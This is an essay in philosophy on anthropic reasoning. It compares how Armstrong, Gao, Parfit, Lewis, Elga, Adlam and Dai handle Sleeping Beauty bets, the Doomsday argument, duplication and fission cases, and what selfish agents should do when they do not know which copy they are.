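Beauty calculated both prices on Sunday, but she buys the coupons after she wakes. To explain why she should still follow the Sunday calculation, Armstrong uses a principle of consistency over time, under which an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her future self won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. He compares this to leaving money in escrow, or being tied to a mast so as not to swim towards the sirens.

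Without this principle, Beauty might abandon a good plan. Suppose she cares about the total and the coupon costs 60p. On Sunday she wants her later selves to buy it. When she wakes, she gives tails a probability of 1/2 and, evaluating causally, considers only the coupon in front of her. Buying now seems to lose her 10p on average, so she refuses. If she did this in a hundred experiments, half of them heads, she would save £30 after heads but give up £40 after tails, leaving her £10 worse off by her own standard.

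The principle has limits. The Monday Beauty can't commit the Tuesday Beauty to anything, because the drug will make her forget. The principle also doesn't apply to selfish Beauties, since each wants the gains for herself, so Armstrong adds another principle for them.

The incubator version has no Sunday Beauty to make a plan, so Armstrong adds a principle of irrelevant outside details. If two problems contain identical agents with the same choices, consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide the same way in both, whatever the history behind the problems. The incubator Beauties can then do what a Sunday Beauty would have wanted. To make the principle plausible, he imagines giving Beauty another drug that makes her forget everything before Monday but leaves her preferences and her knowledge of the experiment intact. When she wakes, someone offers to sell her the missing memories,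 which she would keep only while she makes her decision. It seems that she shouldn't pay, because nothing in them would help her decide.

Armstrong's principle applies only if the preferences are the same in both cases. One could object that two strangers from a machine have less reason to care about each other than two awakenings of one woman, and Armstrong would agree that they may care less. On his principle, a shared past gives the Beauties no further reason to act together once we have specified how much they care about each other, but the principle doesn't give the incubator Beauties a reason to care.

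The two principles cover only identical agents. Anthropic decision theory proper extends the approach to agents who differ, using what Armstrong calls self-confirming linkings. A linking is self-confirming if the agents' belief in it leads them to make it true. Suppose each selfless Beauty has an independent 50 per cent chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at an extra 5p. Both will buy at any price below 2/3 of a pound, whatever they think of the colour, and neither will buy above 2/3 of a pound plus 5p. At those prices, they can correctly assume that they will choose alike. At prices in between, neither will buy, but only if they don't assume beforehand that they will match. If they did, a Beauty who likes the colour might buy while one who doesn't refused, making the assumption false.

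An agent who follows the theory adopts such linkings with anyone who would do the same, then maximises her expected utility given those linkings and the coin's ordinary probabilities. Armstrong claims only that agents who follow the theory can make certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory.

### "Most of us would be right"

Writers often appeal to a group's results without saying that anyone cares about the group. They argue that if everyone in my position guessed a certain way, most of us would be right, so I should guess that way too. Adlam finds this reasoning in Bostrom, who recommends a certain probability to prisoners in a dungeon because "90% of all prisoners will win their bets". John Leslie reasons similarly about people who each received an emerald, pointing out that one way of betting would produce five thousand losers and only three winners. Adlam asks why this should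 matter to a prisoner who wants to win his own bet.

A discussion of the Doomsday argument below Gao's *Why am I Me?* (2023) gives a sharper example. About 100 billion humans have been born. The argument treats my place in the order of births as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. If there will be 200 billion, my chance of being the 100 billionth is one in 200 billion. If there will be 200 trillion, it is a thousand times smaller. Learning my place should therefore make me much more confident that humanity will end early.

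Gao rejects the random draw. A commenter asked him to imagine that a powerful being asks every dying human, "Are you in the last 95 per cent of humans who will ever live?" Those who answer correctly go to a wonderful afterlife, and the others get nothing. If everyone says yes, 95 per cent of humanity gets in, compared with only 5 per cent if everyone says no. The commenter thought even a selfish person should say yes, and that anyone who does has more or less accepted the Doomsday argument.

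Gao replied that the being is asking about me, and that I want an afterlife for myself. The 95 per cent is a fact about humanity, and I could calculate it without knowing that I was one of the humans. In *Perspective Based Reasoning Could Absolve CDT* he objects more generally that people cite the group's success to support a probability about "I", although "I" appears nowhere in the calculation of that success. He adds that they don't agree on how to measure it. In *The First-Person Perspective Is Not A Random Sample* (2022) he says that defenders of self-sampling tend to prefer the average result and defenders of self-indication the total.

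The commenter answered that Gao's objection would rule out ordinary probability too. Suppose an experimenter rolls a fair hundred-sided die once for each of a hundred people and asks each whether their roll was above 5. By Gao's reasoning, guessing yes only helps the hundred people as a group, since my own roll is already either above 5 or not. Nobody would doubt for that reason that I should guess yes. Gao's response is that I don't need the other ninety-nine people, because the die gives my own roll a 95 per cent chance of being above 5. I could roll it a hundred times by myself and expect to be right about 95 times, whereas no such random process decided which human I would be.

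I think Gao is right that the two cases differ. In the die case, the group's success rate and my own chance of success both come from the die, so the group's rate is a good guide to my chance. In the afterlife case, the group's success rate comes from the definition of "the last 95 per cent", and I need a further premise to infer anything from it about my own chances. But this leaves open whether such a premise is true.

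Saying yes also doesn't commit anyone to the Doomsday argument, because the 95 per cent figure leaves out what people know about their place in history. Suppose I know that I am about the 100 billionth human and think totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion equally likely. If the total is 200 billion, the first 5 per cent are the first 10 billion people, so I should say yes. If it is 200 trillion, the first 5 per cent are the first 10 trillion, so I should say no. There is one person in my place either way, so someone who knows all this and wants as many correct answers as possible has no reason to prefer that I say yes.

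Someone who wants the largest possible share of humanity to be right will still prefer yes, because one correct answer is a thousand times larger as a share of 200 billion people than as a share of 200 trillion. The preference for answering as if doom will come early therefore comes from averaging. Armstrong gets a similar result with two coupons. The first pays £1 if a certain event saves humanity from extinction, and the second pays £1 if an unrelated event of the same probability occurs. An agent who cares about the total should value them equally, but one who cares about the average should prefer the second, because it may pay out in a small population, where £1 raises the average more. With populations of 200 billion and 200 trillion and a probability of 1/2 for each event, she should value the second coupon about 500 times as highly as the first. This makes her look as if she expects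 doom, even though she gives survival the same probability as everyone else.

It can even be wrong to aim for a majority of correct guesses. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, a post to an internet mailing list, Dai (2007) imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded your brain into a computer. The scientist rolls a ten-sided die and asks you whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 more copies of you before asking, and they must all answer the same question. You have no hope of escaping, but if you win, he will support your family.

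In ten typical rolls, one produces 91 guessers and the other nine produce one guesser each. If you and your copies always say "0", 91 of the 100 guessers will be right, but your family will be supported after only one roll in ten, assuming it receives the same support however many copies win. If you all say "not 0", 91 guessers will be wrong, but your family will be supported after nine rolls in ten. A parent who cares about the family should therefore choose "not 0".

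The best defence of the group argument is that people often care about others in their position, or have reason to want everyone to follow the same policy. My copies would remember my childhood and love my friends. I might well prefer three of them winning $999 each to one winning $1000, and before the surgery I would want all of them to act on that preference. Armstrong suggests that even a causal decision theorist would want to prescribe linked choices to others, including her own future copies.

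This is a good reason to join the common policy, but it changes the goal, and Gao readily allows that people may have other goals. It also works much better for copies than for humanity as a whole. My exact copies will answer as I do, so I can think of myself as choosing for all of us. But a farmer who died four thousand years ago did not answer as I do, so my saying yes will not get him into the afterlife, even if I care about him.

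### Scoring beliefs by their accuracy

Halfers and thirders might avoid arguments about money by asking which belief is more accurate. Kierland and Monton tried this in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs* (2003), using the Brier score. This is the square of the difference between a person's probability and the truth, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower scores are better. If Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/3, her score is (1 − 1/3)² = 4/9 if the coin landed heads and (0 − 1/3)² = 1/9 if it landed tails.

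After tails, Beauty holds her belief twice, so we have to choose whether to add her two scores or average them. If her probability of heads is p, her expected score is ½(1 − p)² + p² if we add them and ½(1 − p)² + ½p² if we average them. The expected total is lowest at p = 1/3, and the expected average is lowest at p = 1/2.

| Beauty's probability of heads | Expected total score | Expected average score |
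|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/18 |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Each camp therefore wins under its own scoring method. Kierland and Monton give a rationale for each method. A thirder can say that Beauty should want all her opinions to be accurate, so an error she makes twice is twice as bad. A halfer can say that she should care only about the accuracy of her current opinion, and that the average is her best estimate of that accuracy because she doesn't know which awakening this is. Kierland and Monton find neither argument conclusive and regard both goals as permissible.

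De Bona (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty: an Accuracy-based Approach*, shows that the same split appears under every strictly proper scoring rule, so a different measure of error wouldn't settle the dispute. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a person expects her best score only by reporting the probability she actually holds. De Bona also repeats the experiment over several weeks and averages over all the awakenings. The best probability of heads is 1/2 for one experiment and 5/12 for two, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of experiments grows. The cause is the same as with the bystanders, because when Beauty averages over many awakenings, one more barely changes the number she divides by.

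Kierland and Monton are less willing to count copies. In their "Duplicating Beauty" case, God creates a duplicate of Beauty on a duplicate Earth if a coin lands tails. They hold that she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she need not consider other people's errors when forming her own beliefs. They also dislike the implication of the thirder's reasoning that, if God made 999 duplicates after tails, she would have to give heads a probability of only 1/1000.

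For beliefs about the coin, the average score is also Beauty's own score, so she can use it even if she ignores the duplicate's errors. After tails, she and the duplicate give heads the same probability p, and both score p². She doesn't need to know which of them she is, or to treat herself as equally likely to be either. Gao, who is a halfer about the coin, could accept this argument without giving up anything he says about "I".

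He could not accept the same argument for L and R. If both give "I am L" a probability of p, L scores (1 − p)² and R scores p². The average is lowest at p = 1/2, but it is neither woman's score unless p is 1/2. I could treat the average as my own expected score only if I assumed that I am equally likely to be L or R.

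## Self-interest that follows a body or a mind

L and R can't use the average of their winnings to find out what either will get. But "my own reward" may look indeterminate only because Gao treats "I" as primitive. Many philosophers think that a person continues as long as some ordinary relation holds, such as having the same living body or being linked by a chain of memories and intentions. On that view, a selfish woman wants things to go well for whoever stands in this relation to her, and an onlooker could work out who that is.

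Armstrong applies two versions of self-interest to the coupon that costs £x and pays £1 after tails. He points out that even a selfish agent must value some near-future version of herself, since otherwise she would hardly count as making decisions. Whom she values beyond that depends on who she thinks counts as herself, and women who differ on this will pay different prices for the coupon.

### Sleeping Beauty and Snow White

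The incubator can create two women, whom Armstrong names Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. They are identical apart from their names. If the coin lands heads, the incubator creates only one of them.

Suppose the woman buying the coupon is in fact Sleeping Beauty. If she is physically selfish, she cares only about Sleeping Beauty, so when the machine makes only Snow White, Snow White's loss doesn't matter to her. If she is psychologically selfish, she counts whoever exists after heads as herself, because that woman has the same mind. Under either definition, she cares only about Sleeping Beauty after tails, when both women exist. Armstrong gives the following values:

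| World | Probability | Total | Average | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |

If she is physically selfish, the coupon is worth

¼(−x) + ¼(0) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − ¾x

to her, so she should buy at any price below 2/3 of a pound. If she is psychologically selfish, it is worth

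¼(−x) + ¼(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x

and she should pay no more than 1/2. At 60p, physical selfishness gives her an expected gain of 5p and psychological selfishness an expected loss of 10p. The sums are the same for Snow White with the names exchanged, so neither woman needs to know who she is.

The psychological price is 1/2 only because Sleeping Beauty counts Snow White as herself when Snow White is alone and as a stranger when both exist. Snow White has Sleeping Beauty's mind after tails just as much as after heads. If having the same mind were enough to make Snow White's winnings count, Sleeping Beauty would add up both women's gains after tails and pay up to 2/3, like someone who cares about the total. Armstrong can stipulate the rule that gives 1/2 because he takes the columns of the table as his definitions and deliberately avoids the debate about identity. He would rather infer a useful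 concept of identity from an agent's preferences than infer the preferences from a concept of identity.

Both calculations assume that the two women will either both buy or both refuse. Armstrong's principle of consistency over time doesn't cover selfish copies, so he relies here on a principle of irrelevant inside details. Under this principle, agents should decide the same way in two situations if they know that both have the same setup, the same possible linked decisions, and the same value for each agent under each of those decisions. A psychologically selfish woman faces the numbers in the "average" column, so she should act like someone who cares about the average.

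The physically selfish agent's expected value, ½ − ¾x, is half of the expected total, 1 − (3/2)x. Halving every value never changes which option is better, so Armstrong concludes that she should act like someone who cares about the total. But this case needs an extra step, because her values are half of the total only after averaging the two heads rows with equal weights. Before averaging, half of the total after heads is −x/2 in both rows, whereas she has −x in one and 0 in the other.

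Halving does matter to a woman with mixed motives. She will pay up to 60p if she weighs psychological selfishness equally with concern for the total, but only up to about 57p if she weighs it equally with physical selfishness.

### Where the two quarters come from

The fair coin gives the heads worlds a combined probability of 1/2, but it doesn't explain why that is split equally between Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Armstrong calls these weights non-anthropic probabilities, meaning the ones an outsider would assign, and he would be right if the machine tossed a second coin to decide whom to make. Gao could accept that toss as a real lottery between two bodies. But the incubator story doesn't include a second toss, and the machine might follow a fixed rule, such as always filling Sleeping Beauty's room first.

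The rule makes no difference under psychological selfishness, because the coupon costs x after heads whichever woman exists. Under physical selfishness, it strongly affects each woman's break-even price. Let q be the probability that the machine makes Sleeping Beauty if the coin lands heads. Her expected value is then −½qx + ½(1 − x), so her break-even price is 1/(1 + q). Snow White's is 1/(2 − q).

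| Chance that heads produces Sleeping Beauty (q) | Sleeping Beauty's price | Snow White's price |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | £0.67 | £0.67 |
| 3/4 | £0.57 | £0.80 |
| 1 | £0.50 | £1.00 |

In the last row, Snow White exists only after tails, so her coupon is certain to pay. At 75p she should buy and Sleeping Beauty should refuse, but neither woman knows which of them she is. Each woman could get back to 2/3 by giving herself an even chance of having either body before considering whether the machine made it. The average of ½ − x and ½ − ½x is ½ − ¾x, as before. But that even chance is a random-sample assumption. Physical selfishness needs it to yield 2/3 with a fixed rule, though not with a second coin toss.

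The zero in the table is also odd because a woman deciding whether to buy a coupon knows that she exists, yet the calculation for Sleeping Beauty includes a world in which she doesn't. Armstrong compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules for a society without knowing who in it they will be, but he doubts that the veil can extend to not knowing whether one exists. If we drop the zero row and rescale the other two, we get the thirder's probabilities, 1/3 for heads and 2/3 for tails. The coupon is then worth 2/3 − x, so she still breaks even at Armstrong's price of 2/3.

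Gao would object that this treats me as a candidate for creation who might not have been chosen. His selfish price for a ticket on the coin is 1/2, the same as the psychologically selfish price, but he derives it without a theory of what makes two minds the same.

Following the body works better when there is only one body, as in the memory-loss version of Sleeping Beauty. If she follows her body, the winnings from both Monday and Tuesday are hers, and she should pay up to 2/3 without dividing the heads worlds between two people. Neal's Beauty, with her other appointment, can use her average earnings for the same reason. This is an advantage over Gao's view.

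### The bet on being L

The fission game involves no coin toss, and both women certainly exist. Physical and psychological selfishness gave different values only for a world containing Snow White alone, so they give the same values here. The payoffs in the first of the $1000 and $999 games are as follows.

| What both women say | L receives | R receives |
|---|---|---|
| "I am L" | $1000 | $0 |
| "I am not L" | $0 | $999 |

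On either definition, L wants them both to say "I am L" and R wants them both to deny it. A woman who knew which column was hers would know what to say. Under these definitions, L should care about L and R should care about R, but the woman who has just woken can't use them to work out which applies to her.

The coupon avoided this difficulty because it was symmetrical. With equal weights, the policy that suited Sleeping Beauty also suited Snow White, so each could adopt it without knowing her name. Armstrong remarks in a note that identical agents who follow identical strategies can't gain, in expectation, at each other's expense. In the fission game, two identical statements give one woman $1000 and the other nothing. His remark still holds if each woman has an even chance of being L, since she expects $500 from saying she is L, but Gao denies that she has that chance. We can't get it from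 the principle of irrelevant inside details either, because that principle lets us carry an answer over from another situation with the same values for each agent, and the values here are $1000 and $0 for one woman and $0 and $999 for the other.

Even a clear physical difference between the copies wouldn't help. Suppose a machine scans a sleeping woman and builds a duplicate in the next room, leaving the original in her bed. On the view that a person is a particular body, the woman in the bed is the one who went to sleep there the night before. But both wake with the same memories, and neither can tell by introspection how old her body is. A theory of identity over time connects a person with her past and future, but the woman betting on "I am L" wants to know which of the two people she is now.

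### Caring about two successors

Before the surgery, the woman knows who she is, so she doesn't face that question. She has to decide how much to care about each of the people who will wake up.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a similar operation, in which surgeons divide his brain and transplant each half into the body of a different brother. Two people wake up with his character and apparent memories of his life. He argues that if only one half had survived, he would have been the person who received it, since people have lived through the loss of half a brain. When both halves survive, his relation to each recipient includes everything it would have included if the other transplant had failed, but he can't be identical to two different people.

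Parfit thinks the best description is that neither of them is him, but that this hardly matters. He thinks what matters is relation R, which is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause. In ordinary life, R holds between a person and only one future person, and we call it identity. In fission it holds twice, so he writes that to regard fission as death is to "confuse two with zero".

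He also calls the question "Shall I be one of these two people, or the other, or neither?" empty, just as one could know everything that happened when the French Socialist Party split in 1881 without deciding whether the old party had survived as one of the new ones. The question would have a real answer if each person were a separately existing ego that could regain consciousness in either body. Nothing would explain why the ego woke in one body rather than the other, but it might do so at random, as physicists say some particles behave. That would give the woman the even chance she is looking for. Parfit thinks there is strong evidence against such egos.

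So Parfit and Gao agree that she has no probability of becoming L, but only Gao thinks this leaves her without a selfish reason when her successors' interests conflict. On Parfit's view, her relation to each successor is about as good as survival, so for the sake of both she can accept the deal that gives L a million pounds and costs R a penny. He gives no formula for weighing one successor's gain against the other's loss, but equal weights are natural because what he calls relation R holds equally between her and each of them. With equal weights, she would maximise the total. Gao would say that she has replaced her own interest with an aggregate objective. Parfit can answer that concern for one's own future is only concern for those to whom one bears relation R, and that she has two such successors.

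I find this persuasive for a choice made before the surgery. In one of Parfit's examples, someone who wants to be both a novelist and a philosopher can divide and leave one career to each successor, and each will take pride in the other's success. To direct them, he needs what Parfit calls a quasi-intention, an intention about what another person will do. Normally he can't make someone else act just by intending it, but both successors will inherit his quasi-intentions and carry them out unless they change their minds.

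Parfit admits that some conflicts would remain. If I am torn between an unpleasant duty and a seductive desire, I can assign one to each of my two successors, but the one assigned the duty will be as torn as I am and will ask why he should have to do it. If the desire is to elope with someone who wants only one companion, both successors will compete to elope, and the loser may grudgingly do the duty.

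L and R are in the same position when they wake before two buttons, one of which pays £10 to L and the other £6 to R. The woman can go to sleep with the quasi-intention that both press left, and each will wake already intending to do so. But R is not related to L as the sleeping woman was to them both, so if R is selfish, she gains nothing from L's £10. Each woman now has to ask whether she is R, a question Parfit's theory does not cover.

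Philosophers still dispute his argument. Eric Olson has argued that it conflicts with Parfit's own commitments about what exists, and Harold Noonan has concluded from this that the argument must fail. In *Is What Matters Present in a Fission Scenario?*, Muñoz-Corcuera (2024) defends Parfit against Noonan from a conventionalist position. But a selfish planner doesn't need the whole argument. She needs only a reason to care about both successors, and she could have one even if identity also mattered.

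Gao leaves her with less. He thinks that memory identifies her past self but that nothing identifies her future one, and he lets her plan for everyone who will remember being her only while their interests agree. It is hard to see why her concern for them should vanish as soon as one of them stands to lose even a little, unless being her tomorrow requires something more than remembering being her, which Gao denies.

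### Two people before the surgery

Lewis tries to keep the common-sense view that identity is what matters. He thinks of a person as a series of short-lived stages joined by relation R, as a train is a series of coupled cars. In fission, two such series share their early stages, so L and R both existed before the surgery and shared one body.

Parfit objected that this doesn't give people what they want. Suppose one of the two dies soon after the split and the other lives for many years. The one who dies wanted to survive, and another person's long life doesn't satisfy that wish. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replies that the one who dies can't have wished for his own survival alone. A single shared stage did the thinking for both men, so any self-interested thought on behalf of one was equally on behalf of the other. They could wish only in the plural, either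 weakly ("let at least one of us survive") or strongly ("let all of us survive").

Lewis thinks our ordinary wish to survive is mostly the weak one. He borrows an example from a novel by Justin Leiber, in which a company sells survival insurance by recording your mind from time to time. If you die, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a fresh body. The person who dies is lost, but someone who shared his life up to the recording goes on. If that would more or less satisfy you, or if your only worry is about the new body, your wish is the weak one.

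He is writing about survival, but we can extend the idea to money. A woman who expects fission can't selfishly prefer L to R, because the same reasoning would equally support preferring R to L. She can ask only what would be good for "us". This avoids the question of who she is, but doesn't tell her how to combine two people's interests when one of them will lose. If she wants at least one of them to be rich, or if she adds the two amounts together, she should accept the deal that gives L a million pounds and takes a penny from R. But if she wants both to do as well as possible and gives priority to whoever does worse, she should refuse, because R would do better without the deal.

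The restriction to plural thoughts also affects what she can expect. Jacob Ross (2014) imagined that Clive, who has known nothing but torture, must choose between two operations. In the first, a coin toss decides which half of his brain is preserved, and the survivor suffers ten more years of torture. The second is fission, which leaves two successors, and a coin toss decides which of them suffers ten more years and which suffers nine. Ross argued that if Clive is two people all along and cares about his own future, he should prefer fission, because he would then expect 9.5 years instead of ten. This preference seems absurd, because fission only adds another tortured person.

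Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, answers that if Clive chooses fission, there is no single Clive who expects 9.5 years. Two people are thinking one thought, and neither can ask "Will I be the one who is tortured for ten years?" They know that one of them will suffer for ten years and the other for nine, but they don't know how the coin will land. The coin decides whether the man with the left half or the man with the right half suffers longer, and before the operation neither can think of himself as one of those men in particular.

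Noonan and Gao both block an average by denying that "I" can enter the calculation, but they disagree about when. For Noonan, a singular "I" becomes available after the split, and each successor can then be glad or sorry on his own account. Gao allows the singular "I" throughout. He could also accept the figure of 9.5 once the successors have woken, if the coin has yet to be tossed, because a fair coin would decide each man's sentence whichever half of the brain he had. The figure then wouldn't depend on which man is me. Neither view gives anyone a probability of being the man with the left half.

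### Writing "my interest" into a plan

Computer scientist Wei Dai, who invented the example of the uploaded parent and the ten-sided die, has asked whether a selfish plan can survive copying. A comment below his post *Where do selfish values come from?* gives a simple case. You are about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for himself and two units for the other copy. If you are an egoist, according to the comment, you will want him to choose the two units. But he will be an egoist too, so he will take the one. You therefore have a reason to become a different kind of agent before you are copied.

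Armstrong had this sort of pressure in mind when he wrote that selfishness is "not a stable concept". He says agents who can change their definition of selfishness will be motivated to do so. However, before the copying, you prefer two units to one only if you care about both copies, as Parfit recommends, or give yourself an even chance of being either. Someone who does neither has no earlier preference for his later self to go against.

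*Where do selfish values come from?* describes three ways to build a selfish agent, and the resulting agents behave differently when we put them in the place of L and R.

- An agent can value its own perceptions, such as the sight of £10 arriving in its account. This is the closest to Gao's first-person objective. To choose a button, the agent needs a probability that pressing it will produce that sight, and Gao says it has none.
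- An agent can have fixed goals that include a detailed description of itself, written when it was made. A description written before the surgery fits both successors equally well unless it mentions a difference such as the left half of the body. If it does, the agent favours L even when it is R.
- An agent can begin by caring about everyone and drop anyone who hasn't made the same observations as itself. On waking, L and R have observed the same things, so each still cares about both and presses left. R stops caring about L only when she finds out that she is R.

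Dai says that agents of the first and third kinds aren't reflectively consistent, meaning that they would want to change their own values or way of deciding. In his test, a reliable predictor asks an agent for money after a coin lands tails. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have paid the agent a larger sum, but only if the agent was willing to pay after tails. Before the toss, an agent expects to gain by being willing to pay. But an agent that values only its own perceptions, or stops caring about possibilities that its observations exclude, will refuse once it has seen tails. An agent with a fixed self-description avoids the problem, but Dai notes that humans aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

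A commenter suggests that they don't need one, because a person can point at himself. A number that gives a position in a computer's files refers to one set of data on my machine and another on yours, and it keeps working as long as it stays on the same machine. Similarly, the thought "good for me" can refer to L in L's head and to R in R's head without describing either. This gives Gao's primitive self a fairly ordinary mechanism. It also shows why it is hard to express the successors' selfish interests in a plan made before the surgery. The woman can write "do what is good for me" on a card for both to read, but L and R will read it as instructions to want different things.

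Dai sees two ways for a selfish agent to become consistent. It can freeze its present values, so that nothing it learns later will change whom it cares about, or it can rewind them to an earlier state. L and R could rewind by one night and recover the values of the woman who went to sleep, who had reason to care about both of them. Dai adds that someone who rewinds to before her first observation will no longer be selfish. He doesn't say whether an agent should freeze its values or rewind them.

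His own updateless decision theory builds in consistency. An updateless agent chooses in advance the policy that looks best and keeps to it whatever she later observes. The LessWrong page *Updateless Decision Theory* presents this as a solution to conflicts between a person's desires at different times, as when someone keeps snoozing an alarm she set herself. Another post, *Another attempt to explain UDT*, says that until you learn whether it is Monday or Tuesday, you should act as if it were both: "You're all your copies at once."

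This works for L and R only because the theory measures success by what happens in the world as a whole. The agent's values can favour L over R or count them equally, but both women must have the same values. The theory therefore excludes a goal such as "more money for me", which each woman would apply to a different person. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) acknowledges that the theory avoids the inconsistency of such self-referring values by assuming that the agent has none, although humans seem to have them. He lists what to do about them as an open problem. He is also unsure whether it is right to turn disputes between halfers and thirders into differences of preference, and asks where those preferences would come from.

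One commenter on Dai's post thinks the solution is to negotiate. The commenter argues that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and that failing to do so is irrational, much like abandoning a plan because one overvalues whatever is nearest in time. But a woman who presses the snooze button makes herself late for work, whereas if R abandons the plan and presses right, she gains £6 and L loses nothing. R may be letting down the woman she was the night before, but that woman had two successors to consider, and R, if she is selfish, has only herself.

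## Whether I may treat myself as a random member of the group

If R cares only about herself, she should press the right-hand button, but she doesn't know that she is R. The random-sample assumption would settle her choice. It gives me a chance of 1/n of being each of the n copies. If copy i would receive Wᵢ by giving a certain answer, my expected reward from giving that answer is

W₁/n + W₂/n + … + Wₙ/n = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ)/n

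which is the group's average. For L and R, the left button is then worth £5 to me and the right button £3, so I should press left.

This premise would meet both of Gao's complaints about arguments from the group, because the average would be an estimate of my own winnings and would not depend on what the others choose. But I must be equally likely to be any member of the group. If my chance of being L were 1/4, the left button would be worth £2.50 to me and the right button £4.50, while the group averages would still be £5 and £3.

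### Dr Evil and his duplicate

The best-known defence of equal chances is Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, preparing to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. It has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation, where he is reading the same message. If Dup doesn't surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him. Elga argues that Dr Evil should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr Evil, which gives him a selfish reason to surrender.

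Elga's principle of indifference requires equal confidence only between situations that feel the same from the inside and belong to the same possible world. It therefore doesn't require an ordinary person to think there is a 50% chance that she is a brain in a vat, because that situation belongs to a different possible world from the one she believes she lives in.

Elga argues for the equal split by adding a coin toss. Researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads and no effect on the duplication. Suppose that when Al wakes, someone tells him that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga compares this with a case in which the coin decides who wakes. After heads, the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma, and after tails they do the reverse. Whoever wakes in this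 second case has learned nothing about how the coin landed, so he should still give heads a probability of 10 per cent. Al has the same information in the first case, so he should do the same.

Only an even split produces that answer in the first case. If Al had been 90 per cent sure that he was Al, he would have given 9 per cent each to "heads, and I am Al" (0.1 × 0.9) and "tails, and I am the duplicate" (0.9 × 0.1). On hearing that one of these was true, he would have raised his probability for heads from 10 per cent to 50 per cent. If he had been 50 per cent sure, the two figures would have been 5 and 45 per cent, and his probability for heads would have stayed at 10 per cent.

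Many people would accept the principle without this argument, because L and R have the same evidence and nothing in it favours either answer to "Am I L?" Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, replies that such principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. Someone who knows that a coin is fair faces risk and can give heads a probability of 1/2, but someone who has no idea which of two things is true faces uncertainty and may not be able to give any probability, which is close to Gao's "I don't know".

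Weatherson also derives a paradox from the principle. Dr Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of Morgan and wipes each one's memory every fifty years, for ever. He writes each duplicate's serial number on her left leg and the number of wipes so far on her right, both in invisible ink. If the left number is 57, only 58 of the infinitely many possible right numbers are no bigger than it, so she should be certain that the right number is bigger. The same reasoning applies whatever the left number is. But if she starts from the right number, she should be just as certain that it is not bigger. This is a serious problem for the principle if it covers infinite populations, but a defender can restrict it to finite ones, and the fission case involves only two people.

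### Uncertainty with no process behind it

Adlam reaches a conclusion close to Gao's without using a primitive self. If I wake without an alarm, I don't know what time it is, but in every world I take seriously I woke at exactly one time this morning, and my biology determined it. An onlooker could ask how long I slept and use the same probabilities. Adlam calls this superficially self-locating uncertainty. Dr Evil's uncertainty is purely self-locating, because both candidates live in the same world and no process assigned him to one body instead of the other. An onlooker can't share his uncertainty, because she could only ask whether Dr Evil is Dr Evil, and she already knows that he is.

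Adlam holds that rationality requires only that pure self-locating probabilities be consistent. One half of her case is that these probabilities measure how much a person cares about each copy. In an example from *Questioning Self-Location*, one of your duplicates will die before she can spend her winnings. You might prefer to benefit the others, and you would then bet as if you had no chance of being her.

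Adlam also attacks the principle of indifference itself, since a probability might still be reasonable to believe whatever a person's goals. She uses Bertrand's paradox, in which the principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. If I divide the results of a die roll into the six faces, a one has a probability of 1/6. If I divide them into "one" and "not one", it has a probability of 1/2. People choose the first division because they know that dice are made and thrown symmetrically, and they can test it by throwing some. For duplicates, Elga's principle treats each conscious observer as one possibility, but one could instead divide the possibilities by body mass, so that I was more likely to be a heavier duplicate. Adlam thinks nothing could show which division is right, because no process like the throw of a die made me one duplicate and not another.

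This objection works best when the copies differ, but L and R each have half of the old body and half of a new one, so we get 1/2 whether we count people or weigh them. Adlam therefore needs a further claim to deny that 1/2 is required here. She suggests that we shouldn't treat this case like a die roll, because there could have been a reason to favour one face of the die, such as a hidden weight, whereas there could never be a reason to favour L or R. The difference is real, but a defender of indifference can say that it strengthens the case for an even split, since no reason to favour one of them could turn up later.

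She can also use this distinction to answer Elga. In the coma case a coin decides who wakes, so the man's uncertainty is superficial, and he should give heads 10 per cent. When both men wake, the probability of heads given "heads and Al, or tails and the duplicate" depends on how each man has divided his confidence between being Al and being the duplicate. Elga can't insist on 10 per cent in that case without assuming the even split he wants to prove.

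This answer leads to a difficulty in another of Elga's cases, where both men wake and the researchers use the same coin to decide which of them to put into a coma five minutes later. If a man was 90 per cent sure that he was Al and finds himself still awake, the usual rule for updating beliefs takes him to 50 per cent for heads. Adlam avoids this with a different rule, which first fixes the probability of each possible world and only then divides it among the people there. Gao faces a similar difficulty. Al had a 10 per cent chance of staying awake and the duplicate 90 per cent. If my being Al has no defined probability, neither does my staying awake, so I can't apply the usual rule to the coin even though I know its chances. Gao could say that heads simply stays at 10 per cent, as he does when Beauty learns that it is Monday, but then he, like Adlam, would be giving up the usual rule.

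### Any number, or no number

Adlam and Gao agree that nothing selects me from among the copies, and that a group's success can't show what I should expect. Adlam thinks her view supports double halving in the Sleeping Beauty problem, so they agree there too. But Gao says "I am L" has no probability, whereas Adlam lets me give it any probability that is consistent with my others.

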